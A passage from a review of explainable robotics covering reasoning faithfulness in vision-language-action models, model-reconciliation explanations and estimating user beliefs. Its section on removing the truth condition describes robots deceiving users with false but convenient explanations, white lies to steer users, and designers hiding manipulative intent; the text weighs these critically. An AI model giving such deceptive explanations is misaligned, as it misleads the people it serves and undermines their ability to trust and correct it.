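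Three of the researchers graded the answers, without knowing which method had produced them. A more serious limitation is that every problem tested had a known cause in a module with its own explainer, which might not be true of the trip to the pantry. No skill failed on that trip, so the selector would probably choose the planner's explainer, which could report that M_R contained no can but not that the camera had failed to detect one. HEXAR allows one explainer to call another, but the tested version made little use of this.

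### Keeping a language model to the facts

Language models write fluently, but their answers can include things that never happened. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) used a language model for the wording but took the facts from an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations from which software can draw logical conclusions. In their experiment, a robot arm and a person inspected trays of 12 metal cases for computer drives, and the system then explained how two runs of the task differed.

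The method first measures how long each run took, how many inspections it needed, and how often the robot was unsure of its verdict and left the case to the person. For each measure, it finds the narrowest interval that contains at least 68% of the runs, which means at least 13 of the 18. A run is typical if it falls inside all three intervals. Logical rules add further conclusions, for example that the robot left fewer cases to the person in one run than in another. An existing algorithm collects the differences into a long, stiff text, which the language model then makes shorter and simpler.

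For the 153 possible pairs of runs, the most detailed texts shrank from an average of 1,789 words to 132, and their readability score rose from 48 to 85. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues conclude that the new texts kept the meaning of the old ones, because the similarity between them averaged between 0.71 and 0.87 out of 1. But their measure only compares how often each word occurs, so "Run A was faster than run B" and "Run B was faster than run A" would score 1. A better test would check each claim in the final text against the ontology.

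Even if the method scored perfectly on that test, it would still describe how two runs turned out rather than why the robot acted as it did. A run with more doubts had a higher cost, but the robot didn't choose it for its cost. It doubted because its confidence had fallen below a threshold that the researchers had set.

### Robots that write down their reasoning

A vision-language-action model may have no readable facts or rejected plans to consult. Many of these models write out some reasoning before they act. For example, a kitchen robot might write "There is no can in the refrigerator, so I will try the pantry" and then go to the pantry. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call such reasoning functional if it makes the robot act better, and faithful if it reflects the process that selected the action. Reasoning can be functional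 without being faithful, so text that improves the robot's actions may not explain them.

The most obvious failure is a robot that writes one thing and does another. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a robot arm that planned to pick up a can of soup but grasped the cream cheese. They have the model propose several sequences of actions, simulate the outcome of each, and let a second model pick the one that best fits the written plan. On tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways, this performed up to 15% better than earlier methods. It also makes the text more faithful, because the written plan now helps determine what the robot does. However, the robot needs a way to predict what each sequence would do in a real kitchen.

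Reasoning that agrees with the action can still be unfaithful. Foutter and colleagues treat a driving model's output as a chain that runs from the observation o through a scene description z₁, a justification z₂ and a manoeuvre z₃ to the car's path a. They check five pairs of links, where R is 1 if the pair is consistent and 0 if it isn't:

F = R(o, z₁) × R(z₁, z₂) × R(z₂, z₃) × R(z₃, a) × R(z₂, a)

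If the reasoning produces the path, F must be 1. But F can also be 1 when the model computes the path directly from the camera images, without using the reasoning text.

Foutter and colleagues trained a critic, Pinocchio, to detect inconsistent pairs, and rewarded a driving model for outputs the critic judged consistent. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61.4% of the model's outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. Google's Gemini model both labelled the critic's training data and judged these results, which may have favoured the new model, although Gemini mostly agreed with human judges. In a test of 66 scenes with added hazards, such as a fire in the road, the new model both recognised the hazard and acted on it in 7.6% of cases. An existing model, Alpamayo-1.5, did so in 4.6%. Both did badly, and the difference of roughly five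 scenes to three is weak evidence about which model is better.

### Changing the reasoning to see what happens

To find out whether the text affects the action, researchers have to change the text and keep everything else the same. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes doing this by replacing a model's reasoning with a fixed passage before the model gives its decision. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, add a control, because a model might react to any change of wording:

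effect of an edit = change in path after the edit − change in path after a paraphrase

They compare this effect with how much the path changes when they blank the model's cameras. They also check whether each model drives to the side that its own unedited reasoning names. Three of their four models took both tests on the same set of driving events:

| Model | Effect of deleting the reasoning | Effect of rewriting its decision | Drove to the side it named |
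|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

*Effects are percentages of the change caused by blanking the cameras.*

For the fourth model, ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change to compare with rewriting a sentence. A model that can see a truck on its right should arguably ignore a sentence telling it to go right, but it is then steering by its cameras, so the sentence doesn't explain its path.

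AutoVLA usually drives to the side its reasoning names, but the reasoning is a poor guide to why, because deleting the text affects the driving more than changing what it says. Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. A false decision in its text can push the car off course, yet deleting the text changes the path no more than paraphrasing it does, and the side it names predicts the car's direction no better than chance. The chance-level result may partly reflect the measure, which looks at where the path ends. A car can move slightly to the right within its lane and still end up on the left because the road bends.

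Manalu and colleagues also erased objects mentioned in the models' reasoning, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images. The new reasoning no longer mentioned those objects, so it does depend on what the cameras show. But the path didn't always follow the new reasoning. In one case, the direction given in Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning changed from right to left, but its path stayed about the same.

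In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 7,285 questions about causes in street scenes, including what the car would have done if something had been different. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Across the models, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with error in the predicted path (r = −0.1). This correlation compares skills across a small number of models, so it doesn't show whether any one model acts on its reasoning. In a more direct test, reasoning that called for contradictory behaviour didn't change Alpamayo-1.5's path. That test used a single scene, and a larger test by Manalu and colleagues did find an effect.

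Another approach is to add an explainer to the car and test it on people. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) describes CW-Net, a system from MIT and the self-driving company Motional that explains a car's behaviour in easily understood concepts. It works in real time, according to *Motional and MIT AI explains self-driving car decisions* (Daws, 2026). The explanations helped drivers predict what the car would do in surprising situations, where a rationalisation is most likely to fail. But better predictions don't prove that the concepts caused the behaviour, because AutoVLA's text also predicts its direction well.

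The designer of a learned kitchen robot could run similar tests before selling it. One test is to put a can in the refrigerator and see whether both the reasoning and the route change. Another is to leave the refrigerator empty, edit the reasoning to say there is a can inside, and see whether the robot turns around. If the robot ignores the edit, it shouldn't offer that reasoning as the cause of its trip. It can still say, "I'm going to the pantry for your drink", if tests show that it reliably goes where it says it will.

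## Finding what the user is missing when their beliefs are known

Suppose the robot knows from its records exactly why it went to the pantry, and also knows everything the user believes about the robot and the kitchen. It could list every difference between M_R and M_U, but most of them would have nothing to do with the pantry. For example, the user may be wrong about how fast the robot moves, how much it can lift or how many eggs are left. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) worked out how a robot can pick the few differences that matter. They used the term "soliloquy" for the practice of earlier planning systems, which had justified their plans only in terms of their own model.

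### The definition

Chakraborti and colleagues write a model as a list of statements. Each statement gives a fact that holds at the start, a fact the goal requires, a precondition or effect of an action, or the cost of an action. An explanation is a set of changes to the user's list, each adding or deleting one statement.

Let π* be the robot's plan, C(π, M) the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in M. A plan that doesn't work in M has infinite cost there. The robot needs to explain itself when π* is the cheapest plan in M_R but not in M_U:

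C(π*, M_R) = C\*(M_R), but C(π*, M_U) > C\*(M_U)

It then looks for a set of changes, E, that meets two conditions:

1. Every change is true of M_R. It adds a statement that M_R contains and M_U lacks, or deletes one that M_U contains and M_R lacks.
2. The robot's plan is a cheapest plan in the updated model: C(π*, M_U + E) = C\*(M_U + E).

In the kitchen example, where each action has a cost of 1, E contains one item, which deletes "there is a can in the refrigerator" from M_U. That deletion makes the five-step pantry plan the lowest-cost plan, so E includes nothing about the eggs. The first condition, which Sakai and Nagai's formula lacks, excludes the story about the broken refrigerator.

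The method explains why the robot chose this plan rather than any other, because π* has to match or beat every plan the user could think of. If the user has named foils, Sreedharan and colleagues require only that π* match or beat those plans. Suppose the user also wrongly believes that there is a cold can on the balcony, which the robot could fetch in four steps. To show that the pantry plan is the best, the robot has to correct both beliefs. If the user asks only about the refrigerator, the robot can correct that belief and address the balcony only if the user mentions it.

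### How much of the difference to tell

Chakraborti and colleagues list four properties that an explanation should have:

- **Completeness:** the robot's plan is a cheapest plan in the updated model, so the user can't think of a better one.
- **Conciseness:** the explanation contains few changes.
- **Monotonicity:** the explanation stays complete whatever else the user later learns about M_R.
- **Computability:** the robot can find the explanation without too much computation.

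These properties conflict. The robot can easily compute the full list of differences, for example, but the user may be unable to take it in. Each type of explanation gives up something:

| Type | What it contains | Complete? | Monotonic? | Easy to compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full patch | Every difference between the models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan patch | Every difference about the actions in the robot's plan | Not always | Not always | Yes |
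| Minimally complete | The smallest complete set of changes | Yes | Not always | Often not |
| Minimally monotonic | The smallest set that is complete and monotonic | Yes | Yes | Often not |

A plan patch fails in the kitchen example. The user is right about every action in the pantry plan and wrong only about what is in the refrigerator, so the patch is empty.

A complete explanation can leave many of the user's errors uncorrected. Chakraborti and colleagues compare this to schools that teach Newton's physics and leave relativity for college. Their comparison also suggests a risk, since a pupil who later hears an isolated fact about relativity may find that the old lessons no longer make sense.

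### The robot that tucks its arm

Fetch is a mobile robot with an arm and a torso that it can raise and lower. It has to tuck its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. Sreedharan and colleagues include a photograph of a Fetch whose head broke in an accident.

A user asks Fetch to carry a block to another place, and every action costs 1. The user expects three actions: pick up the block, move, put it down. The robot picks up the block, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down, which makes four. The two models differ in three facts that the user doesn't know:

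- **Tuck rule:** the robot can move only with its arm tucked.
- **Crouch rule:** the robot can move only when crouched.
- **Double effect:** tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch.

The robot can also crouch as a separate action. A full patch gives all three facts. So does a plan patch, because they all concern moving or tucking. To find anything shorter, the robot has to check what the user would think after learning each combination:

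| What the user learns | Shortest plan in the user's model | How the robot's plan looks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick up, move, put down (3) | One step too long |
| Tuck rule | Pick up, tuck, move, put down (4) | Best |
| Crouch rule | Pick up, crouch, move, put down (4) | Impossible |
| Double effect | Pick up, move, put down (3) | One step too long |
| Tuck rule and crouch rule | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down (5) | Impossible |
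| Tuck rule and double effect | Pick up, tuck, move, put down (4) | Best |
| Crouch rule and double effect | Pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down (4) | Tied for best |
| All three | Pick up, tuck, move, put down (4) | Best |

The minimally complete explanation is the tuck rule alone. If the robot says "I can't move unless my arm is tucked", the user can no longer think of a shorter plan. But suppose the user then reads in the manual that the robot also has to crouch. Everything they have learned is true, but they don't know that tucking lowers the torso, so they conclude that the robot needs a separate crouch and that its four-step plan can't work.

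Chakraborti and colleagues give a minimally monotonic explanation that prevents this with two facts, the crouch rule and the double effect. A user who knows both will still accept the robot's plan after learning the tuck rule. They also point out that a problem can have several such explanations, and here the tuck rule and the double effect would work too.

This second pair seems better for the user. Someone who knows only the crouch rule and the double effect will think that a plain crouch would work as well as a tuck. The robot's plan is then tied for best, which is enough for the definition, but the user may still ask why the robot tucked its arm, which the tuck rule explains.

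### Searching through possible models

To find a minimally complete explanation, the robot searches through the models it could reach by changing M_U, trying those with the fewest changes first. It runs its planner on each model to check whether π* is optimal there, and the first set of changes that makes π* optimal is the explanation. To save time, the robot first tries changes that concern the actions in π* or in the plan that currently looks best to the user. A designer can also penalize some changes more than others, for instance if users find them hard to understand.

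To find a minimally monotonic explanation, the robot starts from M_R and puts the user's errors back. It looks for the largest set of errors that the user could keep, in any combination, while the robot's plan remains the best. The explanation corrects the remaining errors. With Fetch, the user can do without knowing either the tuck rule or the crouch rule, but has to know the double effect. Once the robot finds a set of errors that stops its plan from being the best, it can skip every larger set that includes those errors. In four test problems with ten errors each, this reduced the number of models to examine from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

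Chakraborti and colleagues tried the searches on three standard planning problems: stacking blocks, operating a planetary rover and delivering packages. They made each user model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the robot's model. The table gives the range over four problems of each kind:

| | Total differences | Minimally complete | Minimally monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 10 | 2–3 changes, 12–127 s | 3–5 changes, 305–1,101 s |
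| Rover | 10 | 1–2 changes, 13–105 s | 1–2 changes, 2,018–3,801 s |
| Deliveries | 5 | 4–5 changes, 71–100 s | 4–5 changes, 9–14 s |

In the blocks and rover problems, the robot could leave out at least half of the differences and still give a monotonic explanation. It could leave out few in the delivery problems, because putting back almost any single error spoiled the plan. The monotonic search finished quickly there for the same reason.

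The time needed to find a minimally complete explanation grows exponentially with the number of differences. In another set of block problems, it took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences and 48 seconds to almost two hours with ten. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* proves that the decision version of the problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class that most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Roughly, the robot has to search for a set of changes under which no other plan is better than its own, and checking each set requires another search through the possible plans.

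A robot can save time by replacing the full check with three easier ones. First, its plan must work in the updated model. Second, either that plan must take less effort than it did before the update, or the plan the user expected must no longer work. Third, each action in the robot's plan must achieve something that a later action or the goal needs. These checks can accept an incomplete explanation. In the balcony example, once the user hears that the refrigerator is empty, the pantry plan passes all three, but the user now expects the robot to go to the balcony. In two of the delivery problems, the quick version stopped at three changes when a complete explanation needed five.

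### Tests on people with outdated maps

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the method on people in a follow-up also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018). In their search-and-rescue setting, a robot moves through a damaged building while a commander outside has only the original floor plan, which doesn't show the rubble now blocking some routes.

In the first study, participants took the robot's place. They saw the true map, the robot's route and the commander's outdated map, and marked the corrections that would convince the commander that the route worked and was the best one. Each participant did this for 12 routes. Twelve people had no further instructions, and most of their explanations corrected every difference between the maps. Another 10 had to use as little information as they could, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. Sreedharan and colleagues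 take this as a sign that people naturally work out such explanations. But the instructions asked for a minimal answer, so the result shows that people can find one on a small map and is weaker evidence about what they would say unprompted.

Participants agreed more strongly that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many wrote additional comments. Some compared the costs of particular routes. Others left out facts that the commander could infer. For example, nobody needs to be told that a corridor is clear if the robot has already driven through it. The 2017 algorithms don't account for what users can infer, so a kitchen robot using them might tell a user that there was ice in the freezer when the user had just watched it pour the drink over ice.

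In the second study, 27 people played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's route and judged whether it was the best one or merely reached the target. They gained 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could also skip the map without losing points, or give up 5 points for an explanation, which came as corrections to their map. The great majority of people who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

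The study also measures the tradeoff in a choice the kitchen robot faces, whether to follow its own plan and explain it or do what the user expects. In this building, the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. Routes that already looked best on the commander's map needed no corrections, but their cost was almost three times as high, at 16. Compromise routes had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction.

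This is reasonable evidence that people can use corrections to a map to judge a route. It is much weaker evidence that the method is better than other ways of explaining, because no group received a different kind of explanation, such as a spoken comparison of two routes. The researchers also knew each participant's model exactly, because they had supplied the map. A majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown, but every route in the study worked, so the study didn't test whether such explanations would also make people trust a robot that was wrong.

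### Uncertain beliefs and continuous quantities

The original method treats each belief as simply present or absent. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) allows for beliefs that the user holds more or less firmly. It starts from a version of model reconciliation in ordinary logic. In the kitchen, the robot and the user both accept that the refrigerator plan fails if the refrigerator has no can. The robot believes that there is no can, and the user believes that there is one. The explanation adds "there is no can" to the user's beliefs and deletes "there is a can", so the user can deduce that the refrigerator plan fails.

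Vasileiou and colleagues then give each of the user's beliefs a weight. For any possible state of the world, ω, its probability in the user's eyes is

P(ω) = exp(sum of the weights of the beliefs that are true in ω) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If "there is a can in the refrigerator" has a weight of 2 and no other belief bears on it, the user thinks it 88% likely. With a weight of 4 they think it 98% likely. The robot looks for an explanation that makes its conclusion more probable to the user while conflicting as little as possible with what they believe.

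This approach could lead the robot to give whichever explanation the user will find easiest to accept. Suppose the can is gone and the refrigerator door is also jammed. Either fact rules out the refrigerator plan, and a user who is sure the can is there will find the jammed door easier to believe. But if the robot mentions only the door, the user will free it and expect to find a drink.

The outcomes of a robot's actions can also be uncertain, as when a gripper sometimes drops what it picks up. Sreedharan and colleagues note that researchers have adapted model reconciliation to such planning problems.

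Other problems mix separate choices with quantities that change continuously, such as a battery's charge or the water level in a tank. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, uses model reconciliation to explain why such a problem has no solution. The method first compares the sequences of steps that each model allows, then uses linear programming to check whether the quantities permit a given sequence. If they don't, it looks for an irreducible infeasible set, a group of constraints that can't all hold together but could if any one were removed. For example, a user might ask the robot to fetch a drink from the garage. The robot has 20% charge left, the trip would use 30%, and the charge can't fall below zero. The robot only has to tell the user whichever of these facts they don't know.

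Sarwar tested this method on models of an automated warehouse and a system for monitoring water levels. The method has a limit that doesn't show up in the kitchen example. Planning for such systems is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists. If the robot's planner finds no plan, the robot may therefore have to say "I couldn't find a way" rather than "there is no way".

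### What the method takes for granted

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot has the user's model, M_U, but acknowledge that in practice the robot would have to learn it. Besch and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic for assistive robots, because users would find it a burden to spell out everything they believe. In their own system for the wheelchair-mounted arm, a language model reads the user's question and the robot's data and predicts where the user's model differs from the robot's, without ever writing out M_U.

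In the Fetch example, a small error in est(M_U) can make an explanation fail. Suppose the robot estimates that the user knows none of the three facts, but they already know the crouch rule. The robot gives only the tuck rule, and the user concludes that its plan is impossible. A minimally monotonic explanation would have worked, because it remains complete whichever of the other facts the user knows. This seems a good reason for a robot to accept the longer explanation when est(M_U) is doubtful. However, the longer explanation doesn't protect against a false belief that the robot has never considered, such as the can on the balcony.

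The method also assumes that M_U uses the same language as M_R. A user may never have thought about preconditions, and a learned robot may have no entry for "can". Sreedharan and colleagues suggest asking the user for a missing concept. The robot shows them a situation where an action fails and others where it succeeds, and asks them to name something present in the successes but not in the failure. If the user answers "the door is open", the robot has a term for its explanation. This works only if the user already has the concept. Sreedharan and colleagues know of no general method for teaching users a new one.

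This approach also assumes that the user can plan as well as the robot. In the second map study, when the route was already the best on their own map, participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the effort of working out the best route. When M_U is already right, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest answering questions about particular alternatives, breaking the problem into smaller parts, or describing one plan of the kind the user had in mind and showing that it is worse than the robot's. One example doesn't prove that every such plan is worse, but it may be enough for the user. They add that researchers are far from being able to model how much reasoning a person can do.

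Finally, the method treats M_R as correct. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a planning assistant, RADAR, that lets the user disagree. In a demonstration, it helped a fire commander plan a response to several fires. It explained some unexpected steps by telling the commander to alert the fire chief before deploying rescuers or big engines. The commander accepted this requirement for rescuers but rejected it for engines, so RADAR changed its own model and planned again.

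### Removing the truth condition

The search can also run without requiring the changes to be true of M_R. The robot then finds the smallest set of changes, true or false, that makes its plan look best. Because the true explanations are still among the candidates, the result is never longer than the shortest true explanation, and it is sometimes shorter. Chakraborti and colleagues pointed this out at the end of the 2017 paper and warned that it would let a planner deceive people with explanations that are false according to its own model.

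*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) gives an example from a search-and-rescue mission. A teammate asks why you are taking a roundabout route. Several piles of rubble block the direct route, and mentioning only one wouldn't explain your choice, so an honest answer has to list them all. You could instead say, falsely, that a certain door is blocked, which would explain the whole route in one sentence.

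The lie works because it fits what the teammate believes. "Once I have a mental model of you, I can manipulate it," Kambhampati told ASU News in *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019). *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get them to eat healthily.

Lies may be harder to compute than true explanations. If two models differ in ten statements, the robot has 1,024 sets of true changes to consider. If it can lie by changing any of 100 statements, it has about 10³⁰ sets. Sreedharan and colleagues describe ways to narrow the search, such as allowing only deletions or only changes that look believable. They also suggest using a language model to introduce new facts in a meaningful way. Chakraborti and Kambhampati formalize such lies in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*.

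Chakraborti and Kambhampati also asked 147 people online whether it was acceptable to mislead a teammate if this helped the team. One group imagined misleading a human, another judged a robot that misled a human, and a third imagined misleading a robot. Opinions on the three kinds of behaviour combined were split, with few people in the middle. People were more receptive to the white lie about the door, especially when the teammate being misled was a robot, and about 60% approved in that case. Once participants heard that the teammate would find out, approval of the white lie disappeared in the two groups with a human teammate.

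We can't infer much from these answers about whether users would accept being lied to, because no group imagined being the one deceived. The questions also stated that the lie helped, which a real robot can't guarantee. Its sensors may be faulty, or it may have overlooked something, and Sreedharan and colleagues expect that people might then judge it more harshly than a robot that had made an honest mistake. The lie about the door could also be dangerous, because a teammate who believed the lie wouldn't use that door to escape.

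In the same survey, participants also considered a better answer, which was to tell the teammate that the left and right blocks weren't connected in the upper part of the map. This was true and about as short as the lie, although the speaker hadn't used it when planning the route. Only 15% of participants with a human teammate objected to it. When the full explanation is too long, a robot can often give a true but less detailed one instead.

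The strongest argument for white lies comes from medicine, where people have long debated whether doctors may prescribe placebos or withhold bad news. In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) compare the ethics of robots lying to people with that of doctors lying to patients. But the comparison doesn't help much with the kitchen or the damaged building, where a lie would only save the listener a few sentences.

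An explanation can meet the truth condition and still mislead people. Sreedharan and colleagues admit that minimal explanations could count as lies by omission, since they may rely on the user's remaining false beliefs to stay short. For example, after hearing only the tuck rule, Fetch's user still thinks the robot can move without crouching.

An explanation can also be true and complete while hiding why someone built the robot to act as it does. *Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025) describes a robot that has to reach a flag. Its designer wants it to pass some advertisements so that its operator will see them. The designer starts the robot facing left and uses boxes to make one passage too narrow for it. If the operator asks about the route, the robot can truthfully answer, "I am wide and need wide spaces." This answer makes the robot's plan the best one in the operator's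 model, but it doesn't reveal that somebody placed the boxes on purpose.

Caglar and colleagues therefore add a second part to the explanation. It shows that every best plan in this setting passes the advertisements, and it describes a change the designer could have made so that the robot could avoid them. Since the designer may not want users to know this, the researchers suggest that users get the explanation from a separate tool that the designer neither built nor approved.

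## Estimating what the user believes

A household robot has to build est(M_U) from evidence, which it can get in five ways:

| Method | In the kitchen | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a type of user | New owners expect cold drinks to be in the refrigerator. | Data from many earlier users | This user doesn't fit the type, or has changed. |
| Infer from the question | "Why the pantry?" suggests that the user expected the refrigerator. | Almost nothing | Users with different beliefs ask the same question. |
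| Watch the user | The user was out when the brother drank the can. | Cameras and constant tracking | The user looked at the shelf without noticing. |
| Ask the user | "Did you think there was a can in the fridge?" | The user's time and patience | The user can't say what they had assumed. |
| Remember past explanations | The robot explained on Monday that it serves pantry drinks over ice. | A stored profile of each person | The user has forgotten it, or never believed it. |

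### Starting from a type of user

Learning a new model for every user would require a lot of input from each one, and the questioning could change what they believe. In *Not all users are the same*, Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2021) therefore have the robot learn a few types of user in advance. Earlier observers, given various sets of facts, label steps of the robot's behaviour as expected or unexpected. The robot uses these labels to find the smallest set of facts that would make its behaviour look sensible to each observer, and groups observers who need similar sets. It stops adding groups when another one would barely reduce the disagreements within them.

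With a new user, the robot starts with a probability b(t) for each type t. It revises this as the user labels more steps:

new b(t) = b(t) × P(the user's labels | type t, facts told so far) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The robot can also withhold an explanation and watch how the user reacts. If a trip to the pantry surprises new owners but not experienced ones, the robot can learn from the reaction whether the user is new or experienced.

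Soni and colleagues tested this on a simulated rescue mission with five types of supervisor. Each message and each unexpected step added a basic penalty of 1. With their best methods, the total penalty was mostly about 1 higher than for a robot that knew the supervisor's type from the start. For a robot that treated everyone as a single type, it was about 12 higher. In another simulation, the grouping merged two of the four types because nothing the observers had seen would have surprised either type.

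Each simulated user had one fixed type, but real people may fit more than one type or change type over time. *Do people's user types change over time?* (2021) found that most respondents' types had changed after six months. That study used the Hexad types, which describe what motivates people, and beliefs about a new robot probably change faster than motivations do. A type is therefore most useful in the first few days, when the robot has little other information about the user. Kopecka and Such suggest that designers could also consider the robot's appearance when estimating what users will assume about it.

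### Working back from the question

A question is evidence about the person who asks it. The numbers in this example are invented. Before the user speaks, the robot gives a probability of 0.7 to the user believing that there is a cold drink in the refrigerator. A user with that belief would ask "Why the pantry?" with probability 0.8, and any other user would ask it with probability 0.2. Once the user asks, Bayes' rule gives

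P(belief | question) = (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 0.90

The robot can now explain that the brother drank the can, or first ask, "Were you expecting me to go to the fridge?" Suppose a wrong explanation has a penalty of 5, a clarifying question has a penalty of 1, and a right explanation has none. Explaining at once has an expected penalty of 0.10 × 5, or about 0.5, so the robot should explain. If the probability that the explanation is right were 0.7, the expected penalty would be 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, and the robot should ask. The two options have equal expected penalties when that probability is 0.8.

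If the user watches one trip to the pantry in silence, the probability that they expect a drink in the refrigerator falls from 0.7 to 0.37, because on these numbers silence is four times as likely from someone who doesn't expect one there. If the user then asks about the next trip, the probability rises back to 0.7. But Stange and Kopp found that people hesitate to ask robots for explanations, so silence is probably weaker evidence than this.

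The decision is sensitive to the numbers. If other users ask "Why the pantry?" with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2, the result drops to 0.79 and the robot should ask. Answers to clarifying questions can also mislead the robot. If one in ten does, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5, which removes the advantage of asking at a probability of 0.7. The example also groups everyone who doesn't expect a drink in the refrigerator, including the user who wonders about the ice and the one who suspects that the robot has gone for crackers. If the answer is "no", the robot still has to find out which of these users it is talking to.

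### Searching for the mismatch

Besch and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, infer what the user believes from the question, without using probabilities. Users of their wheelchair-mounted arm ask things like "Why can't you grasp the apple?" The question shows that the user thinks the robot should be able to grasp the apple, so the robot only has to find where its own data differ from that belief. The search covers four kinds of divergence, over objects and over actions, each in general or in the current scene. It also allows for a fifth, the false divergence, in which the robot can do what the user thinks it can't.

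A language model picks out the action and the object in the question, then searches the robot's data in a fixed order:

1. **Known objects.** If the robot has no such category, it says so. For example, it doesn't know what a pineapple is.
2. **Available actions.** If the robot can perform the action now, the divergence is false, and it tells the user that it can.
3. **Objects in the scene.** If the robot knows the category but hasn't located the object, it says that it can't find a purple mug.
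4. **Blocked actions.** If a precondition is missing, the robot names it, for instance that it must grasp the bottle before pouring. If the action isn't on the blocked list either, the robot says that nobody has trained it to do this.

The search stops at the first mismatch. If the robot hasn't located the can and is also unable to pour, a user who asks why it won't pour the drink hears only about the can. They may move the can into view and then discover that the robot still can't pour.

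The robot answered every question correctly in two demonstrations with the real arm, where the experimenters themselves played the user. A larger test used a digital copy of the robot and 40 episodes, each with a photograph, the robot's model of the scene and a question. Besch and colleagues ran every episode three times:

| Task | Episodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explain that the robot hasn't located an object | 13 | 100% |
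| Explain which precondition is missing | 11 | 78.8% |
| Suggest how to recover from a missed object | 16 | 78.1% |

Many of the errors about preconditions came from odd names in the robot's data. The robot stored a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for an IKEA bag. Adding a dictionary of such names raised accuracy on the precondition task to 92.4%, a gain of four or five answers out of 33. A model that saw the photograph but not the robot's data did much worse on all three tasks, which is good evidence that the explanations depend on those data.

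One author and the language model that had written the answers graded them, and their grades agreed closely. The percentages measure how often the system found the right mismatch; there was no user study to test whether people understood the answers. The 40 episodes covered only two of the five divergences. The method can't yet handle questions about something the robot chose to do, such as "Why the pantry?", though it could answer "Why can't you get a can from the fridge?"

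### When the user corrects the robot

The user's reply to an explanation is further evidence of what they believe, but sometimes M_R is the model that needs to change, as with the drawer it wrongly listed as open. Besch and colleagues' robot then overwrites the wrong fact. If the robot has missed an object, the AI model that searched the robot's data also looks for the object in the camera image and suggests moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the robot adds the object to its model and asks the user to steer the arm towards the object to show where it is. Users can't add new categories of object or new skills this way, because those usually need an expert.

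Overwriting M_R works well when the user is looking at the drawer, but badly when the user is mistaken. Suppose the robot saw the brother drink the last cold can, and the user insists there is still one in the refrigerator. If the robot overwrites M_R with the user's claim, it will go to an empty shelf and lose the fact that would have explained why the can is gone.

*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids this by keeping both claims. The system combines automatic logs with a departing worker's notes to write a report for the next worker. It records the source of each fact and flags contradictions without deciding which claim is right. In 13 cases from a simulated hospital-like task, its reports contained substantially less misinformation than those of a language model that read the same logs and notes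 directly. The kitchen robot could likewise record "camera: no can" beside "user: one can", then look in the refrigerator.

Some of the robot's rules should be harder to change than others. In *Finding Uncommon Ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) propose that users shouldn't be able to edit basic safety rules. Users could change social customs that came with the robot, so a family that eats sitting on the floor could replace a rule that people eat on chairs. They could also teach the robot new things that don't conflict with its existing knowledge.

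A user's actions can prompt a correction even if nobody has asked a question. In *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025), the robot also starts a conversation when a person does something it didn't expect. If the user walks past it and takes a cold can out of the refrigerator, for example, it should ask what it missed. The robot arm in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) makes corrections easier by explaining which feature of the task it needs to learn about when it asks for a demonstration, so the user doesn't have to diagnose the fault by watching it fail.

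### Watching what the user saw

A robot can often infer what a user knows from where they have been. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, built a robot that keeps two maps of a home. One records the robot's estimate of where each object is, and the other records its estimate of where the person believes each object is. When the robot sees the person, it estimates their line of sight from their hips and shoulders, because head direction is hard to judge across a room. It then copies every object in their view from its own map to the person's map. If the person has been out of sight, the robot assumes a plausible path between where it last saw them and where they reappeared, and updates the person's map along that path.

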